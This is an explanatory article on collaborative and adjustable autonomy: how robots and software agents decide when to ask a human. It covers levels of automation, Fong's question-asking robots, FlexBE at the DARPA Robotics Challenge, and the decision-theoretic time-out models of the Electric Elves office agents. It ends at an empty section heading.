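# Collaborative and adaptive autonomy: machines that ask a person to decide, and whether the person stays in control

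## Human control of a machine that acts on its own: the basic terms

Collaborative autonomy and adaptive autonomy are two names for designs in which a machine handles routine matters alone and brings a person in for some decisions. Researchers in robotics, software agents and human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) have developed such designs since the late 1990s. Pilots, drone crews and drivers of automated cars now use related designs, as do people who use AI software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer and may stop to request permission first. These designs are attractive because one person can look after more machines and still appears to make the important decisions. It is hard to establish whether that person really makes them, partly because the vocabulary differs from field to field and sometimes within a single document.

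Suppose a robot is driving outdoors while its operator, out of sight, follows it on a screen. ("Operator" here means anyone who commands or supervises the machine or answers its questions.) Tall grass stands in the way, and the robot cannot tell from its sensors whether it is safe to drive through. Fong, Thorpe and Baur use this situation in *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction* to explain why a robot might need advice. Their companion paper, *Robot as Partner*, lists what a conventional robot can do when its readings conflict. It can wait for the path to clear, which with grass may mean waiting indefinitely. It can look for a way round, which uses time and battery. Or it can ignore the conflict and drive on, which might wreck it.

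The three roboticists added another option, which is for the robot to send the operator a camera image and ask whether there is an obstacle ahead. The operator sees grass and says so, and the robot carries on. The roboticists were writing in 2002, when robots were poor at recognising objects. Current vision software could probably tell grass from a boulder unaided, but every machine has limits, and when it reaches one, the choice is still between waiting, detouring, pushing on and asking.

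### Automation, autonomy and supervisory control

The glossary in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people working with AI systems, defines automation as a device that performs functions without continuous input from an operator. It also quotes an older definition of automation as a machine's execution of a function that a person used to carry out, so what counts as automation changes over time. Under the glossary's stricter definition of autonomy, a system must also respond, with some degree of self-government, to situations that nobody programmed or foresaw. A robot that halts at every sonar echo is automated, while one that detects a conflict between its own sensors and chooses whether to detour or ask a person comes closer to being autonomous.

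Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, point out that automated and autonomous machines are both deterministic and algorithmic, so the distinction between them depends partly on the observer. They compare two machines on which a pilot's life depends. The pilot treats an autopilot as part of the controls and sets a heading much as one picks a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman. They still think the difference is real and attribute it largely to predictability. A pilot can easily verify the autopilot's narrow function, but has to rely on the drone without being able to check in advance what it will do.

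The National Academies' glossary is not consistent on this point either. Its entry for automation treats "fully automated" and "autonomous" as equivalents, although a lift that runs without an attendant is fully automated and cannot handle anything unforeseen. For human control, the label matters much less than which decisions the machine makes and which it leaves to a person.

*Robot as Partner* distinguishes three traditional arrangements for controlling a robot. Under direct control, the operator drives the robot by hand while watching video. Under **supervisory control**, the operator divides the job into tasks, hands them to the robot and then mostly monitors. The operator can still step in by taking over completely for a while (trading control) or by controlling some variables, such as speed, and leaving the rest to the robot (sharing control). Under what roboticists call fully autonomous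 control, the operator sets only an abstract goal and the robot does the planning. Fong and colleagues consider that name a misnomer because the control is rarely fully automatic.

The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described a growing class of supervisory jobs whose holders had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The supervisor is supposed to notice problems, diagnose them and intervene. If the supervisor doesn't notice that the robot can't handle a situation, the robot keeps performing badly or stops. A conventional supervisor has to notice the robot stalled in the grass without any prompting. A robot that asks for help removes that burden, at least for the problems it can detect in itself.

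### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that a machine repeats as it runs. An operator is **in the loop** when the machine waits for the operator's decision, and **on the loop** when the operator watches and can stop the machine. An operator who neither decides nor supervises, or who no longer follows what the machine is doing, is **out of the loop**.

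The operator is in the loop if the robot waits in front of the grass until the operator answers. The operator is on the loop if the robot drives on by default while the operator watches the video with a finger on the stop button. An operator who has left the room is out of the loop, but so is one who is busy with a second robot, or who is watching the right screen without understanding what the robot is about to do.

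These definitions are a reasonable common core, but different fields define the terms differently. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorts robotic weapons by the amount of human involvement. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only with a human command, while an on-the-loop weapon does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, by Merat, Seppelt and their co-authors, defines the three states for drivers by two criteria together: whether the driver has physical control of the vehicle, and how far the driver monitors the situation. A driver with hands on the wheel is therefore not necessarily in the loop.

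The National Academies use "on the loop" for a weaker form of human control than Human Rights Watch does. In their glossary, the term describes people who oversee a system that works too fast, or handles too much, for a person to keep up. Nobody expects these people to intervene before an error occurs, though they may be able to switch the system off or change its behaviour afterwards. Two engineers could therefore agree that a person is "on the loop" of a weapon or trading system but disagree about whether that person could prevent an error. The same glossary uses "out of the loop" for a tendency rather than an arrangement: people who work with automation detect problems later and then take longer to understand them.

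### Levels of automation

The loop terms give three positions. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, wanted a finer division for remotely operated vehicles and manipulator arms working under water, and drew up a scale of ten levels. Later authors usually reprint a condensed version of their table. Four of the levels run approximately like this:

- **Level 1:** the computer offers no assistance, and the human takes all decisions and actions.
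- **Level 5:** the computer executes its suggestion if the human approves.
- **Level 6:** the computer allows the human a restricted time to veto, and then executes automatically.
- **Level 10:** the computer decides everything and acts on its own, ignoring the human.

At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options (all of them, then a few, then one) and the human picks. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first, then informs the human always (level 7), only if asked (level 8), or only if it decides to (level 9). Sheridan and Verplank did not think the technology they had could reach level 10. Their scale set out design options, and most of the interesting ones were in the middle.

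At level 5 the robot needs the operator's approval before it acts, whereas at level 6 silence counts as consent. For example, a level 5 robot might ask whether it may drive through the grass and then wait, so nothing happens if the operator is asleep. A level 6 robot might announce that it will drive through in thirty seconds unless the operator objects, and it would go ahead even if the operator were asleep. The level can also change during a single exchange. In the system that Fong and colleagues built, the robot may raise its own level of autonomy when the operator fails to respond, so it can start by asking a question and end up acting alone.

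A single number per machine is also crude, since one machine does several kinds of work at once. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by splitting a task into four stages and applying levels to each separately:

1. gathering information
2. analysing it
3. choosing what to do
4. acting

They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, because they believed automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them.

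On this model, the robot in the grass has a high level of automation for gathering information, because its sonar and camera take readings without help, and for acting, because the operator never controls the motors directly. Its level for analysis is low, at least for grass, which is why it sends the picture to the operator. Its level for choosing depends on the question it asks the operator.

Fong and colleagues list the questions their robot could ask, and these involve the operator at different stages. In one, the robot shows an image, asks whether the object is a rock, and adds that it will stay where it is if the answer is yes. The operator supplies only the analysis. The choice that follows from a "yes" is already fixed, and the operator cannot reply that the object is a rock but the robot should move on anyway. In another, the robot reports that it has stopped because of collision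 danger and asks whether to disable the safeguards. The robot has done the analysis, and the operator makes the choice. In a third, the robot reports stalled motors and asks the operator to come over and help, so it needs a human at the acting stage.

All of these would count as having a human in the loop, but the person who answers the rock question is labelling a picture, while the person who answers the safeguards question is accepting a risk to the machine. To find out what a person contributes to an automated decision, we need to ask at which stage they contribute.

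### Neighbouring terms for shared and changing autonomy

Much of the research since the 1990s concerns machines whose level of autonomy varies, so that they make a larger share of the decisions at some times than at others. This research has produced several terms that are easy to confuse, though each concerns a different question. The least familiar, situated autonomy, comes from the computer scientist Henry Hexmoor.

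| Term | Its question | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative control | Who asks? | The robot asks the operator, and uses the answer as one resource among others |
| Adjustable autonomy | Can the machine's share of the decisions change while it works? | Yes; the term leaves open who changes it |
| Adaptive autonomy | Who changes the level? | The system itself |
| Adaptable autonomy | Who changes the level? | The operator |
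| Situated autonomy | Autonomy relative to what? | One goal in one situation; it is not a fixed trait of the machine |

These five terms can describe the same robot. Suppose the robot in the grass detects that its operator is slow to answer and starts dealing with small obstacles by itself. Its autonomy is then adaptive. If the operator instead tires of questions about grass and changes a setting so that the robot stops asking them, its autonomy is adaptable. Both are cases of adjustable autonomy. On Hexmoor's view, the robot might also be autonomous with respect to staying upright on this slope while depending on the operator to cross this patch of grass. Fong, Thorpe and Baur distinguish their own design from adjustable autonomy because the adjustments are made through dialogue between human and robot, but they also describe the robot's autonomy as varying with the operator and the situation.

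Authors use these terms differently. Some apply "adaptive" and "adaptable" to autonomy, but the National Academies apply them to automation and call the umbrella category "flexible autonomy". They define adaptive automation as automation that changes its own level or performance in response to time, human performance or state, or some other predefined feature of the team. Lyons and colleagues use "adaptive automation" more narrowly, for automation that reacts to a detected change in the person's state, such as physiological signs of a high workload. Only the National Academies' definition covers a system that takes over at a set time regardless of the operator's condition.

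"Collaborative autonomy" has two separate uses. It can be a loose umbrella term for machines that share decisions with people. In military robotics it often means that several vehicles coordinate with one another while a single operator oversees the group. An experiment by Fong and colleagues fits the first use. One operator ran a reconnaissance task with two robots, each of which could send questions, and software put the most urgent question first. The robots collaborated with the operator but did not need to cooperate with each other. Fong and colleagues doubted that one person could keep helping robots individually as their number grew, and suggested having the robots work in formation, which is much closer to the military use.

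### Three questions about the person's say

Terms like "in the loop" and "level 5" describe an arrangement between a person and a machine. None of them establishes that the person is in control, and three further questions remain open.

**Does the person have the formal say?** A person has the formal say if the machine's action depends on their answer. At level 5 it does. In collaborative control it may not, so the operator is closer to an adviser than to a commander. This is easy to overlook because the robot asks the operator questions. Fong and colleagues write that the robot may need to weigh an answer rather than accept it at face value, for instance when a novice answers a safety-critical question.

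**Does the person's input improve the outcome?** Answering this requires comparing the outcome with what the machine would have done alone, and counting the time spent waiting for the person. Fong, Thorpe and Baur found that a simple answer, even from a novice, often got a struggling robot moving again. They base this on a handful of trial scenarios and give no measured comparison, though it is plausible in the case of grass. It may not hold when an operator overrules a correct detour or answers too late.

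**Does the person understand what is being decided?** Some definitions combine this question with the other two. The National Academies, for example, quote a definition of meaningful human control as the ability to make timely, informed choices that lead to the best possible outcomes. But a person can lack this understanding even when the robot waits for permission and the outcome is good. Suppose the camera image shows grass but not the ditch behind it. The operator sees grass and answers "yes", and the robot, which has waited for permission, acts on the answer. If the ditch turns out to be shallow, the outcome is good, but the operator still did not know what the "yes" was permitting.

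## Collaborative control: the robot asks the operator questions

Under direct or supervisory control, a robot in trouble depends on its operator to notice. Fong, Thorpe and Baur named their alternative **collaborative control**. In *Collaborative Control*, Fong (1999) proposed that the human should not always be "in charge" and that the robot should work as a peer and make requests. The system would treat its operator as an "imprecise, limited source of information, planning and capability", much like its other noisy modules. The robot has to cope with a sonar that sometimes reports an obstacle that isn't there, and with an operator who sometimes misreads a picture or is away.

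Operators can still give commands and choose where the robot goes, but the robot now asks them for help with perception and judgement. Fong (2001), in his thesis *Collaborative Control*, added that this lets a person make up for the robot's weaknesses without having to respond at a critical moment. That is convenient for the operator, but it requires a robot that can manage without a timely answer.

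### How a question reaches the operator

The lowest layer of the system is a safeguarded controller. It drives the robot where the operator has sent it and monitors for collisions, rollover, overheating and a weak battery. When a reading crosses its limit, the controller stops the robot. This protects the robot while the operator is busy and leads to many of its questions, because a robot that has stopped for safety has to ask whether to go on.

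A module that needs help sends a message to a program named the QueryManager. The message contains the question, a priority, an expiry time and sometimes a camera image. Fong and colleagues' robots could ask for a yes or no, or for a number. The robots and the operator had a vocabulary of about thirty messages between them, rather than natural language.

Each question also has minimum scores for the accuracy and expertise of the person answering it. The software keeps a profile of the operator with matching scores, which the designers guessed for three types of user. A novice gets 30 for accuracy and 30 for expertise, a scientist 50 and 100, and an expert 100 for both. The profile also records how often the person can take questions. None of these values changes during use, so a novice who answers well keeps the same scores.

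The QueryManager filters out questions that don't suit the operator. On these figures, only an expert is accurate enough to receive the question about disabling the safeguards. "Can I drive through?" requires 50 on both scales. If the software compares the numbers directly, a novice never sees that question, which would seem to conflict with the roboticists' remark that even a novice can get a robot out of trouble. Either way, an estimate the designers made in advance determines which decisions the operator is asked about.

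When the operator signals that they are free, the QueryManager shows the most urgent remaining question. In one office trial, a cardboard cat in the robot's path led to the same kind of exchange as the tall grass, and the robot drove on after the operator answered yes.

If nobody answers before the expiry time, the QueryManager discards the question, and an operator who had not yet opened it never sees it. What the robot does next depends on the question. Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) describe a surveillance test in *Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control* in which a robot near a door detected movement, sent an image, asked whether this was an intruder and said it would follow him if the answer was yes. They suggest that if the operator stayed silent for some time, the intelligent choice for the robot might be to start following anyway, until the operator told it to stop. Other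 safeguards hold the robot still until an answer arrives. An operator who doesn't know which rule applies therefore can't deliberately use silence to make the robot go or stay.

### Eight volunteers and a robot that asks

In *Robot, asker of questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) studied how people respond to such a robot. Eight volunteers, six men and two women aged 23 to 38, each spent about an hour driving a Pioneer robot round a cluttered laboratory in Lausanne, using a handheld computer that showed the robot's camera view. None knew the system, although three had some experience of remote driving and five had studied engineering. The researchers used a questionnaire to sort them into novices and experts, and configured the software to match. Novices had to explore the room, while experts first had to get the robot through a narrow doorway.

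The researchers considered measuring workload but decided they would find out little from numbers about how people learn to use a system. They chose contextual inquiry, in which the researcher watches someone work and keeps asking questions such as "Why are you doing that?" To make sure the robot would ask for help, they fed it false sensor readings, including a rise in temperature at the same scripted moment in every session, and stalled its motors with a hidden remote emergency stop.

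A small indicator blinked whenever the robot had a question. The volunteer had to notice it, click on it and enter a reply, and could not drive in the meantime. Some volunteers put off answering for long periods, especially while steering through tight spaces. Others stopped what they were doing each time the indicator blinked, always putting the robot's questions ahead of the task.

The scripted temperature rise made the robot stop and ask what its safety limit should be. One volunteer, identified by the pseudonym Janeway, replied, "I'll set it really high so I won't be bothered again." Another, Chakotay, also set the limit as high as he could. A third, Worf, raised it only slightly and expected the robot to ask again later. The researchers attributed the difference to personal preference. Their instructions may also have contributed, since they had told all the volunteers that the robot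 would only suggest values it considered safe.

Janeway was nominally in the loop, since the robot stopped, asked her and acted on her answer. But her answer was a threshold, which she chose to keep the robot from asking again when the temperature rose, so it also settled those later questions. A designer who counted answered questions would still record this exchange as a success.

Other volunteers stopped answering. The battery voltage dipped whenever the robot turned on the spot, so the robot repeatedly asked about low power. A volunteer named Neelix began to assume that a blinking light meant the same question as before, and compared the repeated questions to email spam. Another volunteer, Picard, was steering through a narrow passage when the robot asked the temperature question, then "Can I drive through?", and then what its maximum speed should be. Its speed was set to 38 centimetres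 per second, and it recommended less than 37. Picard said he was tired of answering and ignored the robot until a safeguard prevented it from moving without a reply.

Some questions expired before anyone saw them. Janeway learned only after her session that she had missed several, and said she would have answered at once if she had noticed. Three others saw the light go out and wondered what they had missed. The system kept a log of the dialogue. They looked at it when the researchers reminded them, but rarely opened it again, even when they noticed more questions disappearing.

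Novices still reported that the dialogue helped them understand the robot's problems, and experts, though more easily annoyed, found that it kept them aware of what the system was doing. Two volunteers used the dialogue to get the robot through narrow openings. They steered it into the opening, waited for it to ask whether it could drive through, and said yes. The other volunteers never got it through such gaps. Neelix complained, however, that the picture did not make clear what the robot proposed to drive through, so an operator who said yes might be guessing.

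Eight interviews in one laboratory are enough to show that these reactions occur. Usability researchers often use samples of this size because a few users run into most of the faults in a design. But the study can't establish how common any reaction is. It also can't establish whether the questions improved the robot's driving, because nobody drove it without them. The stakes were low, since the volunteers knew that the heat was simulated, and an interviewer who keeps asking "why?" draws attention away from the robot. Fong and colleagues write that their evidence does not guarantee that dialogue is always beneficial, and propose controlled comparisons with manual driving.

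### FlexBE: steps that wait for confirmation

In the Lausanne system, most questions arose when a sensor reading crossed a limit or the software could not interpret a scene. Developers can also write questions into the task beforehand. *Collaborative Autonomy Between High-level Behaviors and Human Operators for Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Romay, Kohlbrecher and colleagues, 2016) describes one such system, the Flexible Behavior Engine (FlexBE). Two teams used it on humanoid robots at the 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest run by the Pentagon's research agency. Each robot had an hour to do eight tasks, such as opening a door and turning a valve, over a deliberately poor radio link. People could not make every decision in that time, but the teams still wanted to use their operators' perception and judgement.

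FlexBE represents a task as a chain of steps, for example moving the hand to the door handle and then closing the fingers. Each step can end in several ways, such as success or failure, and developers give each outcome a threshold of Off, Low, High or Full. A supervisor sets the robot's autonomy level and can change it at any time during the run. The robot moves on to the next step by itself only if the outcome's threshold is lower than the autonomy level. Otherwise it suggests the next step and waits for the supervisor to confirm it. With the level at High, for instance, the robot continues after outcomes marked Off or Low but waits after those marked High or Full.

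The robot can also request information from the operator. Before the robot can open a door, the operator has to lay a virtual model of the door over the sensor data, because the software does not recognise the door by itself. Romay and colleagues observe that the task program can treat the operator as just another system capability, which is very close to Fong's 1999 idea.

On the second day of the finals, one team's robot walked to the door, moved its hand to the handle and asked for permission to proceed. An operator saw that the hand was in the wrong place and corrected it before the supervisor gave permission. By the team's account, the robot would otherwise have missed the handle. After turning the handle, the robot asked whether to turn it further or push. The operator saw that the hand was out of place again and adjusted it. Turning the handle took several more attempts, and when the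 robot was slow to respond, the operator finished the motion by remote control.

The team later compared the two ways of working in the laboratory. An operator working alone opened the door in 3 minutes 52 seconds and turned the valve in 4 minutes 53 seconds. With FlexBE running the steps and people confirming some of them, the times fell to 2 minutes 12 seconds and 2 minutes 19 seconds. Romay and colleagues describe the door result as twice as fast and the valve result as 150% faster, but based on the overall times in their table, the door task was about 1.8 times as fast and the valve task about 2.1 times as fast.

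These figures are better evidence for automating the steps than for asking the operator's permission. The team reports a single time for each condition, the robot stood still throughout because of a damaged leg sensor, and more than one person helped in the FlexBE runs. Nobody ran FlexBE with the confirmations switched off, so their effect on the times is unknown. The misplaced hand is better evidence for the confirmations, though it is only one incident.

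On the first day of the finals, communication trouble had stopped the robot from planning its arm movements, and an operator had to take over and open the door largely by remote control. Romay and colleagues concluded that the program should carry out a task in the same order a human operator would, so that a person can follow it, step in and hand control back. Operators on many other teams had found it hard to take over when their automation failed. Work on FlexBE continued after the contest, and Conner (2023), in *FlexBE*, presented a version for ROS 2, a widely used set of open-source robot software.

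### CoBots: help from whoever is nearby

Fong's robots and FlexBE both rely on someone whose job is to run the robot. The CoBots, wheeled robots that Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso worked on at Carnegie Mellon University from about 2010, can also ask people nearby for help. A CoBot has no arms, so it asks someone to press the lift button. It can also ask for help in working out where it is when its own estimate becomes too uncertain. With this help, it can travel between floors and run errands in an ordinary office building.

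The robot asks for help with the lift because of a permanent limitation that its designers knew about, so it can ask every time, however certain it is of its position. To ask about its location, it must first detect that it is uncertain. In both cases the helper may know nothing about the errand and has no authority over it, so a person who presses the lift button makes the trip possible without deciding whether it should happen.

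### Uncertain decisions and important decisions

A robot that asks when it is unsure picks decisions by how uncertain it is, whereas an operator would presumably pick them by what is at stake. The cardboard cat prompted a question even though very little depended on the answer. The volunteers in Lausanne could also put questions to the robot, but hardly any of them did. One of them, Odo, said he had expected that "anything important would be asked by the robot". Fong and colleagues took this as a sign that robots may not need to support questions from people. It could equally be a warning, because nothing in the design guaranteed that the robot would ask about everything important.

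RockFinder, a module they built to study planetary exploration, shows how he could be wrong. It searches camera images for objects that match a colour signature and consults the operator about each match. The operator can in effect say, "Tell me when you find something interesting," and leave the search to the robot.

Suppose the signature fits reddish rocks, and the robot passes a grey meteorite that the operator would have valued more than anything else on the route. RockFinder compares the colours, finds no match and sends nothing. The QueryManager can only rank the questions it receives, so it has nothing to show, and the operator's expertise makes no difference. Later, a reddish lump of soil matches the signature and the robot asks about it. The operator looks at the picture and correctly answers "no". By the end of the day the operator has answered every question and has good reason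 to believe that the robot reports whatever might matter, but has never been shown the meteorite.

Making the robot more cautious would not help much here. If the developers loosened the colour match, the operator would see many more reddish lumps before the first grey rock appeared. Formulas for when to ask can account for how serious a mistake would be, but they also depend on the machine's estimate of how likely the mistake is, and here that estimate is wrong. The robot can also misjudge hazards this way. A forward-facing sonar gets no echo from a staircase leading down, and the robot may treat the missing echo as clear floor.

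The designers could reply with a fixed list of decisions that always go to a person, however confident the machine is. For example, the robot might have to send a view of all its surroundings before it leaves any site, giving the operator a chance to spot the meteorite. FlexBE already works partly in this way. The developers had written a check of the hand's position into the door task, so the operator could catch the error even if the robot had not detected it. If Full is also the highest level of autonomy that a supervisor can grant, an outcome marked Full always waits for confirmation.

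Such a list only works if the robot can tell when it has reached a listed item. A robot can reliably detect that it is about to leave a site, but a rule that it must ask before abandoning anything valuable would fail for the same reason that RockFinder did. The developers also have to foresee the decision, and each item they add means another interruption. Picard and Neelix lost patience within an hour, and repeated permission requests from AI software agents present the same problem. A FlexBE supervisor who tires of confirming steps can raise the level of autonomy, which stops many requests at once, much as Janeway did with the temperature limit. Developers can give a few steps the highest threshold so that the supervisor can't turn off those requests, but then the developers have judged, before the task begins, which decisions are important enough to need a person.

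## Adjustable autonomy: when a machine should hand over a decision

Research on adjustable autonomy, in which a machine's share of the decisions can change while it works, often uses decision theory to weigh the disruption of interrupting the operator against the harm of a mistake. Fong's robots and FlexBE do not make this comparison. The machine assigns a number to each possible outcome of an option, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then picks the option with the highest total, called the expected utility. This gives a precise rule for when to hand over a decision and, if delay makes the outcome worse, for when to take it back.

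### Act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this idea to LookOut, a calendar assistant from Microsoft Research. When an office worker opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut could then fill in an appointment, ask whether to do so, or do nothing.

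Each option has one utility if the operator wants the appointment and another if not, on a scale from 0 to 1. Horvitz gives no values, so these are only an illustration:

| Option | Appointment wanted | Appointment not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

Asking is slightly worse than acting when the operator wants the appointment, because they have to reply first. It is much better than acting when they don't. If p is the probability that they want it, the expected utilities are:

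- **Act:** p
- **Ask:** 0.9p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.2p
- **Do nothing:** 1 − p

Doing nothing and asking are equally good when 1 − p = 0.7 + 0.2p, which gives p = 0.25. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.2p = p, which gives p = 0.875. The program should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.25, ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.875, and act without asking when p is above 0.875. If it could not ask, it would need only one threshold, at p = 0.5.

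The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the operator is concentrating on something else, so the program should require a higher probability that the action is wanted before it acts. Questions also interrupt people. Suppose a needless question to a busy operator is worth only 0.4 instead of 0.7. The thresholds become 40% and 80%, so the program asks less often and acts alone in some cases where it would have asked before. If the value drops below 0.1, asking is never the best option. An operator who hates interruptions therefore gives up some decisions to the machine, as Janeway did when she raised the temperature limit.

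LookOut let its operators set the utilities, or just the two thresholds. In one mode, an animated character asked the question and waited for a time that depended on the estimated probability, or longer if it heard the operator say "hmmm". If no answer came, it made a "respectful, apologetic gesture" and disappeared. Silence did little harm, since the program then did nothing and the operator could still open the calendar by hand. But the formulas for choosing between acting and asking have no term for how long an answer takes.

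### Electric Elves and the five-minute time-out

Delay mattered much more in Electric Elves, a system of office agents at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe using it in their own research group. Each researcher had a software agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. The agents reached people through their workstations, mobile phones and Palm handhelds, some of which had GPS to track the user's location.

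Friday's hardest regular decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user could usually predict this better than Friday, but might not answer when asked. While Friday waited for a reply, colleagues could be waiting in the meeting room.

The first version of Friday learned from examples. It recorded about a dozen facts about each situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the replies to build one decision tree (a set of branching rules) for what to do and another for when to hand over control. When the second tree indicated a handover, Friday waited indefinitely for the user's answer. Colleagues turned up at the meeting and wasted their time because no answer came.

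The researchers then added a time-out. If the user did not respond within five minutes, Friday acted by itself. This improved matters, but four failures followed once the agents ran round the clock:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, having generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose.
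- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, after overgeneralising and then reaching a time-out.

According to the researchers, only two of these failures involve the time-out. The cancelled meeting with the director came from a learning error, and a longer wait would not have helped if Friday was confident enough not to ask. The agent that delayed a meeting almost 50 times was correctly applying a rule it had learned. Each delay was reasonable on its own, but together they came to about four hours, and the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

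The effect of the five-minute time-out also depended on how quickly users tended to answer. On average, they took five minutes at a workstation, an hour on a Palm handheld and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. If answers arrive at a constant rate, as the researchers assumed in their later model, 63% of people at a workstation answer within five minutes, compared with 8% on a handheld and about 0.2% for presentations. The time-out therefore left most decisions with workstation users but took nearly all of them away from handheld users, although both had received the question.

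A designer who sets a time-out also has to choose what happens when it expires. LookOut did nothing, while Friday took whatever action its rules selected, including cancelling a meeting. In a weapon, what the system does when nobody responds can determine whether people live or die. Even in an office, it makes little sense to choose the waiting time without considering how much harm the machine's own decision could do.

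### Planning when to take control back

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed time-out with a calculation. Their model has four elements:

- **Decision quality** is the expected worth of a decision by the person or by the machine. It combines the chance of a mistake with the harm the mistake would do.
- **Response probability** describes how likely the person is to answer at each moment.
- **Wait cost** is the loss that builds up while the decision remains unmade, such as the time of colleagues in a meeting room.
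- **Actions that buy time**, such as postponing the meeting, reduce the later wait cost but have a cost of their own.

The machine uses these to plan a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps that pass a decision between human and agent and, if necessary, postpone the deadline. Scerri and colleagues write H when the human has control, A when the agent has it and D for an action that postpones the deadline. In H(5)A, the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes for an answer and decides by itself if none comes. The first version of Friday used H whenever it handed over a decision, and the time-out changed this to H(5)A. In HDA, the agent asks the human, postpones the deadline if no answer comes, and eventually decides alone.

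For "ask, then take back control at time T", the expected utility is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, S(T) is the probability that none has arrived by time T, W is the wait cost, and Q_H and Q_A are the quality of the person's and the agent's decisions. The integral covers the cases in which the person answers by time T. For each moment, it subtracts the wait cost so far from the quality of the person's decision and weights the result by P(t). The remaining term covers the cases in which the agent takes over at T, and it also subtracts the wait cost up to then.

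Suppose the human's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 4, and answers arrive at a constant rate of 0.2 a minute, so the average wait is five minutes. Each minute of waiting gives the agent a 0.2 chance of getting a decision worth 6 more than its own, so waiting is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 a minute. The agent should keep waiting until the wait cost is growing faster than 1.2 a minute. Differentiating the equation with respect to T gives the same condition.

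If the wait cost after t minutes is 0.05t², it grows at 0.1t a minute and reaches 1.2 after 12 minutes. By then the person has answered in 91% of cases. If the wait cost is 0.5t², it reaches that rate after only 1.2 minutes, when the person has answered in 21% of cases. The equation also shows how other strategies would do:

| Strategy | Expected utility, wait cost 0.05t² | Expected utility, wait cost 0.5t² |
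|---|---|---|
| Agent decides at once | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | 7.5 | −15.0 |
| Ask, take over after 5 minutes | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| Ask, take over at the best moment | 7.7 (after 12 minutes) | 4.7 (after 1.2 minutes) |

The five-minute time-out does nearly as well as the best strategy when delay is cheap. When delay is expensive, it does worse than never asking at all. Waiting indefinitely is slightly better than the time-out in one case and disastrous in the other. (These figures leave out the deadline in the researchers' model, after which waiting costs nothing more.)

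The person decides equally well and equally quickly in both columns, and the agent's decision is worth less than half as much as theirs. Yet the person's share of the decisions falls from 91% to 21% because waiting now does more harm. The rule that makes the best use of the person also leaves them fewer decisions as time gets short. An engineer who follows it correctly will build a system that consults its operator about urgent matters but usually acts before the operator replies.

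Higher stakes can also justify a longer wait. If the person's decision is better by 60 instead of 6, waiting is worth 12 a minute, and the agent should wait for 12 minutes even with the steeper penalty for waiting. The person therefore keeps decisions where the machine's mistakes would do much more harm than the delay. In an emergency, mistakes and delay often both do serious harm, so who decides depends on which harm the designers estimate to be greater.

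The agent's best choice also depends on how the wait cost grows. If it rises by a steady 1 a minute, which is always less than 1.2, the agent should ask and never take control back. If it rises by a steady 1.5 a minute, the agent shouldn't ask at all. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if the person is equally likely to answer at every moment and the wait cost doesn't accelerate, an agent that has handed over control should leave it with the person indefinitely. A time-out is useful when the wait cost accelerates or the chance of an answer falls.

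### Buying time for an answer

An agent can also postpone the moment at which delay becomes expensive. Suppose it reschedules the meeting at time Δ. The equation for this strategy charges any later decision, made at time t, with a total delay cost of:

W(Δ) + [W(t − D_value) − W(Δ − D_value)] + D_cost

The first term is the cost of waiting before the postponement. The part in brackets is the cost of waiting afterwards, calculated as if D_value fewer minutes had passed. D_cost is the cost of the postponement itself, such as the annoyance to colleagues.

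In the example with a wait cost of 0.05t², suppose nobody has answered after 10 minutes and the agent postpones the meeting by 10 minutes, at a cost of 1. The wait cost then grows as slowly as it did at the start. If the person answers at minute 15, the total cost is 5 + 1.25 + 1 = 7.25, compared with 11.25 without the postponement. The slower growth also means the agent should take over at minute 22 instead of minute 12, and by minute 22 the person has answered in almost 99% of cases. At minute 10, the postponement is worth making if it costs less than about 3.5.

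Postponement helps most when the chance of an answer is neither very low nor very high, because an absent person won't answer in the extra time and a person at their desk would probably have answered without it. The model also guards against repeated delays, like those of the agent that postponed a meeting almost 50 times. Because each postponement annoys people more than the one before, a plan with one long delay scores better than one with many short ones. The researchers also gave a fourth postponement an infinite penalty.

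This option works only when something can be postponed. A meeting can start late, but a robot that has already begun to slide down a slope may have nothing it can delay. A designer who wants the operator to have enough time to answer should therefore look for ways to slow the situation down as well as send the question faster.

### Seven months with the Fridays

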